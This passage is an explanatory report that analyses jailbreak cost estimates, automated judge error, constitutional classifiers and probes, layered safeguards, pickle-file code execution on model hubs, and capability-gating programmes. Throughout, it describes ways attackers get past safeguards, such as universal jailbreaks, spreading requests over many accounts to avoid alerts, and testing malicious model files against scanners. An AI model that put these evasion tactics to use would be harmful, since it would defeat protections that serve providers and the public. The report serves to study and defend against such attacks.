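Here c is the average price of one attempt, and n is the average number of attempts per combination. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and continues only if at least four succeed. Confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 attempts in total, the number needed to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. If a share s of the combinations passes the first check, n = 8 + s × (103 − 8).

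N is the number of combinations tested. W is the sum of their chances of passing both checks, which is roughly the number of working jailbreaks in the pool. N / W is the number of combinations the attacker should expect to try. The last factor, r, is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and higher if they share many of the same techniques.

For example, suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 20% of combinations pass the first check, 20 out of 1,000 are universal, and r is 2. Then n = 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27, and the expected cost is 0.05 × 27 × 50 × 2 = $135.

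This formula gives higher figures than the simple averages:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The choice of method changes which domain looks weakest. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by the simple average, at $24, but by the formula it was the most expensive of the four domains in which anyone had found a jailbreak. The ranking of the models is more stable: when Timm and colleagues varied the formula's settings, Grok was always cheaper to break than Gemini, and the other two models always cost far more than either. But if the attacker skips the first check and fully tests every combination, Grok's median cost across the domains rises from $164 to $925.

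The dollar figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't show what a criminal would pay. They cover only the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also treat human labour as free, as did the research that Apruzzese and colleagues criticised. The formula leaves out the loss of an account, although the attacker would have to send hundreds of harmful requests before confirming a jailbreak.

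### Zero successes in 1,000 tries

No random combination was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent random draws would be (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test can rule out only shares above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws.

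Because 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 of them working.

The cost floor comes from the same reasoning. With no successes, W would be close to zero and the cost would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3. The resulting $14,200 appears wherever random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. That figure depends mainly on how much FAR.AI tested. Ten times as many failed attempts would have raised it about tenfold without the models being any safer. It therefore can't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT, or whether either is harder to break than Grok in biology.

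The floor also applies only to someone drawing from this pool at random. An attacker with a technique outside the 67 might succeed for a few dollars.

### When the judge is wrong

Three automated judges, all using the small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored every response. One rated how fully the response complied, another checked whether it addressed the request, and the third measured how many of the expected harmful details it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed all three.

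FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 responses by hand. The judges had wrongly marked 2.3% of the true failures as successes (false positives) and missed 23.6% of the true successes (false negatives). If those rates applied to every jailbreak, the reported success rate would be:

reported rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

A jailbreak that worked 75% of the time would score about 58% and fail the test. To score 75%, it would have to work about 98% of the time.

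That is probably too pessimistic. For the two weaker models, FAR.AI hand-checked a sample deliberately chosen to include about equal numbers of responses that the judges had marked as successes and as failures. A jailbreak that nearly always works produces few responses marked as failures, so the judges have fewer chances to miss a success. It is also hard to believe that 385 of the expert's 500 combinations worked at least 98% of the time on Grok. In the hand-checked sample, about 97% of the responses marked as successes were real successes, and 28% of those marked as failures were actually successes. At those rates, a reported 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 80%. Either way, the test was stricter than its 75% threshold suggests and probably missed some universal jailbreaks.

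Biology is the most affected, because the judges missed 33% of the true successes there. By the first calculation, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. These misses may partly explain the absence of universal biological jailbreaks, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the plain biological requests before any of the four models could answer, and the same judges did find ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

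The judges' miss rate on the two stronger companies' models is unknown. The hand-checked sample included 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models, but after a second review none counted as a true success, so there was nothing for the judges to miss. The second review covered only the responses on which the judges and the first human labels disagreed. It could therefore raise the judges' measured accuracy but not lower it, because nobody rechecked the responses on which they agreed, where both might have been wrong.

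False positives hardly affect FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, because a judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attacks won't wrongly flag 54 of 72 responses. But they can badly distort a test in which real successes are rare. Suppose a team runs 10,000 attacks on a well-defended chatbot, 100 of them work, and the team's judge has the same overall error rates as FAR.AI's. The judge will flag about 76 real successes and 228 false ones, so three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. The reported success rate will be 3%, three times the true rate. People can check the 304 flagged responses in a day or two, but they are unlikely to read the other 9,696 to find the 24 real successes that the judge missed.

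### Attackers outside the test

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't change approach after a refusal.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to measuring an adaptive attacker by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk by Davies, reports that they succeeded against every system they tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, and those for other harmful content took about ten minutes. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. This measure includes the time experts spend thinking, which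 FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out, but it depends heavily on who the expert is.

FAR.AI also tested the models only in conversation, without giving them tools or letting them act as agents. The results therefore don't cover an attacker who gets a coding agent to break into a network one step at a time, or the outsider who sends the email assistant hidden instructions. A company choosing a model for the email assistant would learn more from a test like GPT-Red's.

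No one checked whether the harmful answers were correct. A response had to be specific enough for an expert to assess, but the people who labelled the sample weren't experts in chemistry or biology, so a confident, detailed and wrong protocol would have counted as a success. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which jailbroken frontier models kept their abilities, so many of the answers may well have been correct. But a correct answer might still add little to what the attacker could find elsewhere, and FAR.AI didn't measure this uplift.

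The models have also changed since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, includes November 2026 results for newer models. Jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's results. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt works, while FAR.AI counts combinations that work on most requests in a domain, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

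Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the November competition, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. This rate per attempt doesn't show how much the attackers differed. About three-quarters of them never broke a model, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 successes each.

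## How are filters and file scanners designed for an attacker who studies them?

A fairly simple filter would probably stop most of the people in Gray Swan's November competition. Builders have to worry more about the minority who study each refusal and try something else. To plan for them, builders train the filter differently and prepare for someone to get past it.

### From a written policy to a filter

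Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how to build a filter against an attacker who wants help with a long process, such as making a chemical weapon, and would have to ask a model many detailed questions. A jailbreak that worked on only one of those questions would be of little use, so Anthropic designed the filter mainly to stop universal jailbreaks.

The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and allow. It allows a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. A language model used the list to write large numbers of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then had many of these translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filter would learn to recognise a dangerous subject even when it was disguised.

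The harmless examples used to train a filter have to resemble the harmful ones. A filter trained only on questions about weapons and questions about cooking could get a perfect score by blocking every mention of a toxin. It would then block a nurse's question about how to treat a poisoned patient.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the model's answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer partway through. An attacker therefore needs wording that passes the first classifier, gets the model to comply and produces an answer that passes the second.

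Builders also have to choose the threshold score at which the system blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but refuses more legitimate users, such as nurses. One way to set it is to choose an acceptable refusal rate, then find the threshold that produces that rate on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's successor system, used a refusal rate of 0.1% for calibration. Fixing the rate also makes comparisons between filters fairer, since a filter could otherwise look better just by being stricter.

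When someone breaks the filter, the team can describe the new type of attack to the model that writes the examples, generate thousands of variations and retrain the filter on them. This is much faster than waiting for thousands of real attacks, but it fixes only the weaknesses the team knows about.

### How well did Anthropic's filters work?

In Anthropic's first large test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking an early version. They all had the same ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

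The researchers had a language model grade answers against a list of topics that a full answer would cover. An answer had to include a minimum number of them, and the model also checked for technical depth and concrete steps. Like FAR.AI's judges, it could measure how complete an answer was, but not whether the instructions would work in a laboratory.

The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient one. Of 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with the lenient version. That version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the early version and the 0.38% was measured on the lenient one, so quoting them together makes the filter sound better than either test showed.

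In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. This fits what Nasr and colleagues found when they retested other defences.

The original output classifier judged each answer without the question, so attackers could exploit it by making the answer look innocent on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together.

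Running such a classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they put a lighter one in front of it and passed on only the suspicious exchanges. Suppose, for illustration, that the first check adds 1% to the compute for every answer, and the second adds 50% but runs on only one answer in 20. Together they add an average of 1% + 50%/20 = 3.5%. The first check can also have a low threshold, because a false alarm triggers the second check rather than a refusal.

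The lightweight check includes a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. It also tends to make different mistakes from a classifier that reads the text. An attacker might disguise a request well enough to fool a separate classifier, but to answer the request, the model must still represent its meaning internally, and the probe may be able to detect that.

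The finished system needs a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier used alone, and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That is 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests, compared with 38,000 extra refusals at the original system's rate. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is strong evidence that the system can withstand a casual attacker, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a group that could work on the problem for a year. The hours aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier tests because the testers and rewards were different.

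### Barriers along a chain of steps

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, describes a larger set of safeguards. In its threat model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps before causing severe harm. In biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their own experiment, so it worries less about one bad answer than about someone who can keep asking. In hacking, it expects useful help to take dozens to hundreds of turns.

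OpenAI puts barriers at several points along this chain. It trains the model to refuse. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers also monitor the internal activations and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological and cyber topics and sends any relevant content to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply OpenAI's policy, which can block the answer. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and may restrict or ban them, and it reserves the most sensitive help for verified users.

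According to OpenAI, needing a separate jailbreak for every turn makes the effort of an attack rise exponentially, but this depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an attack has ten steps and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the attacker can retry, each step takes two attempts on average, so the whole attack takes about 20. If a single failure gets the account banned and the attacker has to start again, the chance of completing all ten steps with one account is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000, so the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts. Without bans or some other penalty for failure, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

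A universal jailbreak removes most of this difficulty because the same method works at every step. OpenAI therefore used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and 0% after OpenAI made further changes.

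That 0% applies only to an attack that OpenAI had already studied. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects more testing to find similar ones. Its testers had advantages a criminal wouldn't, including the exact policy wording, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and immediate feedback from the classifiers. But their success is a good reason not to treat 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search as a measure of how hard the system is to break, because such a search can spend a very long time on the kinds of attack its designers thought of and miss others that work.

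### When layers fail together

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three when their errors are independent, but 10% do when every layer misses the same attacks. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to miss the same attacks.

The GPT-5.6 system card reports the share of dangerous examples that the monitoring system caught when checking prompts, when checking answers, and overall. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the two checks' mistakes overlap. The fourth column below shows what the overall figure would be if those mistakes were unrelated.

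| Domain | Prompts | Answers | Overall, if mistakes were unrelated | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts an example as caught when either check flags it, then checking prompts as well as answers seems to have added less than one percentage point in cybersecurity over checking answers alone. The overlap isn't surprising, because the two checks use similar monitors on two parts of the same conversation. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the system may do better on typical misuse.

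Layers can fail together for other reasons too. If the written policy leaves out a type of harm, every classifier trained on it will probably miss that harm. An attacker who steals a verified user's account gets past several barriers at once.

One layer can also hide the failure of another. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the outside classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, while variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete system would not have revealed the problem, and OpenAI might have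 released a model with one working layer while believing it had two.

### What changed after GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The threat model now explicitly includes attackers who take over trusted accounts and users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products so that each request looks acceptable. For accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, the model refuses more kinds of request and the monitors use more context.

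OpenAI also trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks better. In a test without outside filters, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts about hacking, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe biological requests, the rates were 98.2% and 10.3%. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had attacking models write these prompts to beat its older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

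The Astra card reports 200,000 GPU-hours for automated red teaming. This figure covers one part of the work and leaves out the computing power used by the attacking models, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than before. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI made changes to stop them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

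In SecureBio's tests of the two models with safeguards on, the share of harmful biology requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, an increase that a biologist would probably notice.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also get worse from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, reports that the company saw such a decline in GPT-6.2 and responded by adjusting what the models refuse. A builder therefore has to repeat old tests on every new model, even if the filters around it haven't changed.

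### 95 true alerts among 10,000 false ones

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter will produce 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones (0.001 × 9,999,900), so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real.

Wrongly flagging one harmless request in 1,000 may be acceptable if an alert only blocks an answer, because the user can rephrase the request. It is not acceptable if an alert leads to a ban. A team that investigates each alert by hand would also have to read more than 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one.

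Catching every malicious request would hardly help, since it would add only five true alerts. Cutting false alarms by 90% would remove 9,000 of them, but attackers make this hard by deliberately writing requests that resemble those of students and security professionals.

A builder can also make each false alarm less disruptive. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI accepts that this will hinder some legitimate users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

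Counting alerts by account makes more sense for bans and investigations. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that each send ten, plus five attackers who each send 20. The team reviews only accounts with at least three alerts. It will almost certainly find all five attackers, because the filter catches 95% of what they send. If the false alarms are spread at random, the chance that an innocent account gets three or more is about one in eight million, so the team should expect to review almost no innocent users.

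In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to biologists, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their requests, about 70 of them will have three or more alerts. The team then has to review 75 accounts, including five that belong to attackers, which is far more manageable than 10,000 alerts. But nearly all the innocent people flagged for review are biologists, who may have the most to gain from using the model. A reviewer would need other evidence to distinguish them from attackers, such as where they work or whether their questions form a plan.

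Attackers who know about the rule can open 100 accounts and send one malicious request from each. No account will then reach three alerts, so the builder also has to look for accounts that belong together, for example because they share a payment card or send requests that continue one another. OpenAI takes a similar approach to people who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting individual requests and disrupting coordinated campaigns as separate tasks.

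However, account-level evidence arrives late, and the attacker may already have several useful answers by the third alert. Such evidence works best against attacks that need a long chain of requests. It does little against someone who needs only one answer, so a builder still needs a filter that can block immediately.

### Why opening a model file can run code

Attackers can test their files against a scanner on their own computers, so its builder usually can't watch them practise the way a chatbot provider can.

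Many developers download models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. Some of these models are stored in pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which can include calls to other functions. A program follows these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add some that steal passwords, and they will run before the developer uses the model.

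*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) demonstrated this safely. The researchers altered model files so that loading them would create a small text file, then loaded them with four common tools and checked whether the text file appeared. If it did, an attacker could have run any other code the same way.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files without running them and displays a warning if it finds something dangerous. The scanner compares a file's instructions with lists of allowed and forbidden patterns, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025). People have found many malicious models on the site, some used for phishing.

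### Blocklists, allowlists and safer formats

A list of forbidden functions works against an attacker who copies a known attack, but it works badly against one who studies the scanner. The builder would have to list every function that can be made to run something dangerous. Python and the packages installed with it contain an enormous number of functions, and many that look harmless can be used this way.

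Attackers can also test whether a file gets past the scanner before anyone else sees it. They can run an open-source scanner themselves, or upload the file to a new account and check for a warning. This works even if the builder keeps the scanner's rules secret. The attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and nobody bans them for it.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* shows how incomplete the lists were. The researchers found 22 ways that five major AI frameworks could load pickle data, and existing scanners completely missed 19 of them. They also collected 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. The researchers reported the problems to the scanners' makers, so some of the gaps have probably closed, but an attacker can still look for functions that a longer list omits.

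With an allowlist, the loading program accepts only the few kinds of instruction that an ordinary model file needs and rejects everything else, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The attacker then has to cause harm using only the approved instructions or find a mistake in the program that enforces the list. However, some legitimate models contain unusual components and won't load. If this happens often, developers may get used to turning the protection off.

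PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, made this kind of restricted loading its default in January 2025. A few months later, its developers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let attackers run code through the restricted loader. Fixing it with an update was a much smaller job than trying to list every dangerous function in Python.

Safer formats leave out instructions for the loading program altogether. A file in safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, contains the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. The scanner only has to check that the file has the right structure, instead of determining whether any instructions are malicious.

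An attacker can still look for bugs in the program that reads the file, or train a backdoor into the model's weights, which neither an allowlist nor a safer format would expose. Some models also come with separate Python files that the developer has to run. If a publisher offers a model in both pickle and a safer format, the safer format doesn't protect developers whose software picks the pickle version.

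## How do capability gates decide who may use what?

A filter often has only the text of a conversation, so it can't tell a hospital's security engineer from a criminal who types the same words. Capability gates use other information, such as a model's test results, a user's identity or the action an AI agent is about to take. Developers place gates at three points and plan for a different attacker at each.

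| Gate | What the developer decides | Attacker the developer has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Whether to deploy a model, and with which safeguards | A novice or an expert team that the model could help to cause mass harm |
| Access | Which users get which functions | Someone who wants a restricted function and can't pass as a legitimate professional |
| Action | What an AI agent may do without approval | An outsider who tricks the agent or steals its credentials while the user does nothing wrong |

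### If-then thresholds

At the release gate, the developer decides in advance which capabilities would require which safeguards. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could help a novice make and use a known weapon, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or do all the engineering without human help. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers whether a model would make up for attackers' lack of skills, people or money. It assumes that mid-tier states, terrorists and criminal groups lack what they need for the worst operations, such as a multi-billion-dollar theft from international banks.

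Anthropic calls its biological and chemical thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Developers have mostly used tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. If making a weapon requires a certain skill, and a model fails a fair test of that skill, the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may still lack other skills needed to make the weapon.

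Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is over the threshold, and that any model over it would pass the test. If only 5% of models below the threshold would also pass, a pass raises the chance to about 69%. If 95% of models below the threshold would pass, a pass raises it only to 10.5%, and the developer learns almost nothing. As models improve, nearly every new model passes a test that used to be informative.

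Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), states that the model "saturated most of our automated evaluations". Those evaluations therefore no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy that Anthropic calls ASL-4. That threshold covers what a model could do by itself, without a human attacker, but tests for misuse can become uninformative in the same way.

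*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, points out that one experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a threshold of 100. Anthropic still judged the model to be below ASL-4, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, who probably knew the model well but were also judging their employer's product.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that if a model aces every test for a property, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that the tests were inadequate. Anthropic went some way towards this. Its higher standard requires sabotage risk reports, and it had committed to write them for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, it explains, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". Developers can assume the worst fairly easily when that means writing a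 report. They give up much more when it means keeping a model from the public, so they will be more tempted to argue about whether a model has crossed that kind of threshold.

*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, notes that the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. This change reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rule.

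### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Both statements can be true because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. The older wording, which Zhang quoted, referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that made a decent team much faster might cross the threshold under the old wording but not the new one.

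In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a trial in which people used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was or which technical details mattered.

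The estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models, but the plans remained poor. Giving the poor plans more weight is reasonable, since an attacker gains little from reaching a bad plan quickly. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably didn't cross the threshold, but wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it.

He also doubts that this method would catch a step change in advance. Each new model does a little better, and at some point someone will find a way around the failures that hold these models back. If a user does this by building better tools around a model already on sale, the change will come after the trial has ended.

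*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's decision on that earlier model depended mostly on trials with people. Such trials are slow, and with 16 participants per scenario, only a large improvement would show up reliably. Better automated tests could be repeated as tools improve, but the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers add warning levels below the main thresholds, based on which of an attacker's bottlenecks a model has reduced. For example, a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 could trigger tighter access before anyone had to decide whether a model could replace a world-leading expert. Anthropic already takes precautions before it is sure they are needed. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, even though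 it judged the model to be below CB-2.

### When defenders and attackers ask for the same thing

Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so refusing these requests does little harm. Refusing cybersecurity requests can do more harm, because the same tool can help both defenders and attackers. A port scanner, for example, finds the ports on a network that accept connections, which helps engineers secure the network and criminals break into it.

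*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI tests whether a model can tell malicious requests from innocent ones. Graders score the request before they see the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the response by what the user would still have to do. A user who gets only an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, and working code removes the first of those steps.

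The more harmful the request, the less help a model can give before it fails. Scale records a medium-severity finding when a user asks for a way to check their own code and the model supplies a working attack scanner. The same scanner is a critical finding if the user named a target. Graders look at the whole conversation because an attacker may ask for a tool in several innocent-looking pieces. They also disregard cover stories, such as a user's claim to be a penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems).

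In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 prompts to six models. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it benefits if they worry about misuse. The gap between 44% and 1% is still too large to blame on a few mistakes by the judge. But the prompts were single messages, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. A model that refused everything would also have scored 0%, although Scale's method treats refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

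Disregarding cover stories makes sense because anyone can type one. It also means a real penetration tester can't get help just by explaining the job, and needs some other way to prove the work is legitimate.

### Trusted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a capability gate that began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who could show they worked in defence. SecurityBrief US describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

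With GPT-5.6, anyone can ask for help finding a flaw in code or learning about security. OpenAI blocks ordinary users from using AI agents to search for flaws on a large scale and from combining several flaws into one attack. Verified users can get more help with work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. They must also turn on stronger account security or lose the extra access.

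A separate programme for biology admits only organisations, after OpenAI has checked each one and its planned use. Its members can get some help that OpenAI blocks for everyone else, but neither programme unlocks the highest-risk assistance or turns off monitoring.

Anthropic makes finer distinctions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | What applicants provide |
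|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, plus registration details for an organisation, and a description of their work |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Also evidence of professional testing, such as accreditation or certified staff |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Also proof that they may test such systems, and details of what the Red Team tier blocks |

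Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the Specialized tier. In all tiers, it still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Some of the conditions depend on the applicant's honesty. An organisation applying for the Red Team tier attests that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices. A false attestation gives Anthropic a reason to remove a member, but the member will already have had access.

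### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used a stricter gate for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It kept the model from the public and gave it to a selected group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the members. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more.

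These organisations were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The head start matters because attackers can also move quickly once a flaw is public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

Glasswing's members got a model with few restrictions. *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card, says that classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block it. Protection therefore depended mostly on the choice of members, and it gets harder as the group grows. For example, if each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting its access leak, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

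In June, Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, stayed restricted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.2 models, and organisations now apply for Mythos through the verification programmes.

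Customers can also get a restricted model's results without being able to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. They cannot ask it for an exploit. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who submitted someone else's code, so this safeguard depends heavily on the rule that customers may scan only code they own.

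### Stolen accounts, insiders and other providers

An identity check at sign-up doesn't control what happens to the account later. VKTR, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

Anthropic limits the damage from theft by requiring members to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in that week will work for three and a half days on average. In the theft described earlier, criminals used a key for about three weeks. But a thief who is still inside the company's network can take the next key too. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys even in the Defense tier, and will require logins that resist phishing.

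OpenAI's terms for business customers forbid them to share or sell their access, and require them to report suspected misuse immediately and to pay if a violation leads to claims by third parties. A security company will probably take these terms seriously because it has a reputation and money to lose, but someone selling access under a false name won't. OpenAI acknowledges on the application form that it doesn't expect the programme to prevent all misuse.

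Malicious insiders pass identity checks because they are who they claim to be. A professional background can't rule out misuse either, as the scientists whom Anthropic blocked over possible weapons work show. Monitoring helps less than usual because a penetration tester's ordinary requests look like an attacker's. The tester's employer is more likely to notice misuse, since it knows which systems the tester is supposed to attack. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, which gives an investigator something to compare the requests with.

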